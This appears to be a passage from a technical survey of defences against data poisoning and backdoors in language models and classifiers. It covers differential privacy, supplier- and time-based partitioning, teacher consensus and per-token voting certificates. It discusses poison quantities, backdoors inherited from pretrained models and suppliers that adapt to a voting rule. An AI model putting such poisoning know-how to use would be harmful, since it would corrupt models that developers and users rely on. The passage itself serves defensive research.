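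The noise also reduces what the model learns from clean examples. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), a study of targeted poisoning, reducing the attack's success rate below 15 per cent lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) calls differential privacy both a strong and a weak defence, because it works whatever the attacker's goal, but only if the attacker controls few examples and the developer accepts the noise.

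Ma and colleagues found that their attacks did less damage than the theory allows, so the protection in practice may be stronger than the guarantee. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes an early study in which differentially private training gave some protection against certain poisoning attacks but did poorly against backdoors. It also cites Jagielski and Oprea, who argued that differential privacy does not in itself defend against poisoning.

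*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) shows how much differential privacy can reduce a language model's performance. The researchers pretrained a one-billion-parameter model at *ε* = 2, counting each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one example. It scored 52 per cent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 11 per cent on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Gemma 3, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, scored 71 and 40 per cent. The researchers estimate that the private model is about five years behind ordinary ones.

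They aimed to protect privacy and did not test poisoning, for which the guarantee would be very weak. Under the guarantee at *ε* = 2, a single poisoned sequence can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to 7.4, and three by up to about 400. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment would fill about 410 sequences. Some documents appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately.

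### One supplier with many examples

Certificates stated as a number of poisoned examples offer little protection if one supplier controls thousands of examples, because a fixed rule would spread them over every part of the training data. The proof also works for units other than single examples. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends it to networks of linked items, where examples are not independent. The proof mainly requires that the choice of part for each item not depend on the value of any other item.

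A developer can therefore put all of one supplier's data in the same part and measure robustness by the number of malicious suppliers instead of poisoned examples. If 20 models, each trained on one supplier's data, vote 14 to 6, the result withstands three malicious suppliers, however many examples each provides. This works only if the supplier records are accurate and no supplier uses several names. A developer with four suppliers could withstand at most one malicious supplier.

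Defences can also use time to limit the effect of poisoning. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that the number of poisoned examples is a poor measure of effort when adding more takes almost none. They propose certificates based on how early an attack begins or how long it lasts. If each model learned from a different month's data, for example, an attacker active for less than a month could affect at most two of them.

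*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, without a certificate, for language models whose training data comes from only a few suppliers. The method fine-tunes one "teacher" model on each supplier's data, then combines the teachers' predictions to write new training answers for a fresh model. The simplest rule gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it, then rescales the results to sum to one. If two teachers give a token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, its score before rescaling is 0.01.

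In one test, two suppliers' datasets both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it to begin them with a different unwanted word. The final model ended 94 per cent of 320 answers with a joke and never used either unwanted word. The method also nearly removed hidden preferences for particular animals that had been passed on through number sequences.

The developer has to decide how many teachers must agree. When only three of four suppliers taught the joke, requiring all four to agree removed it completely, while requiring three kept it in 81 per cent of answers. But requiring only three can also let harmful answers through. When some of the four teachers had learned from bad medical advice, the share of bad answers under that rule was 1 per cent with one such teacher, 16 per cent with two and 45 per cent with three. Narang and colleagues did not test suppliers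 who knew the rule and adapted their data to it.

### From classes to text

Voting on whole answers works poorly for text, because two good answers rarely match word for word. When the vote is on one token at a time, the proof for each token assumes that the earlier tokens are fixed, but poison that changes one token also changes the context for every later one.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) certify generated text by having all the models vote on one token at a time, adding each winner to the answer before the next vote. A passage's certificate is the smallest of its tokens' certificates. If three tokens withstand nine, six and seven changes to the training data, the passage withstands six, because with six or fewer changes every token stays the same, so each later vote starts from the same text.

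They also certify that an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful text, which is often easier to guarantee. Suppose 20 models give ten votes to one token, eight to another and two to a harmful one. Two poisoned examples could make the second token win, but making the harmful token win outright would take six.

Their largest test used a small language model that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100. In the median case, an attacker would need to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. Accuracy was 67 per cent, up from 40 per cent before fine-tuning. Running all the models in turn on one processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3, though running them in parallel would avoid most of the delay.

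The guarantees for longer answers are much weaker. The next table shows results for OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, after training on human preferences split into 20 parts. In the run-off version, a second vote decides between the two leading tokens.

| Guarantee | 1 change | 5 changes | 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts whose first token cannot change (%) | 95 | 70 | 46 |
| Average number of opening tokens that cannot change | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
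| The same, with a run-off | 8.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| Average number of tokens before a chosen harmful answer could take hold | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |

Ghitu and Wicker also tried an existing attack that poisoned 10 per cent of the preference data, far more than any of these certificates covers. Voting reduced its success rate from as much as 49 per cent to below 6 per cent in every test. The proof does not cover this result, because every part probably contained poison. The attack was also not designed to defeat a vote. Ghitu and Wicker still regard backdoors with triggers as an open problem for their method.

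### When the models share a poisoned starting point

All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model, which is probably why they agreed so closely after fine-tuning on just 100 examples each. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model contains a backdoor, every model that votes can inherit it, and the data is no longer separate in the way the proof requires.

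*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adapts randomised smoothing to protect text classifiers against triggers planted by poisoning. The method makes several copies of the model with random noise added to the parameters nearest the output, randomly edits the input and takes a vote. It guarantees, with a stated level of confidence, that a trigger cannot change the answer if it changes no more than a certain share of the input's tokens. The limit is on the length of the trigger, not on the amount of poison, and the method does not cover generated text.

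Splitting the pretraining data as well would restore the proof but would be impractical. Dividing the 260 billion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model into 500 parts would leave only enough data in each part for a 26-million-parameter model.

Splitting the training data also removes rare knowledge. If only 100 training examples mention a certain disease, at least 400 of 500 models see none of them and cannot learn about the disease from the training data. This happens because the guarantee limits the influence of any small group of examples, whether they are genuine or poisoned.
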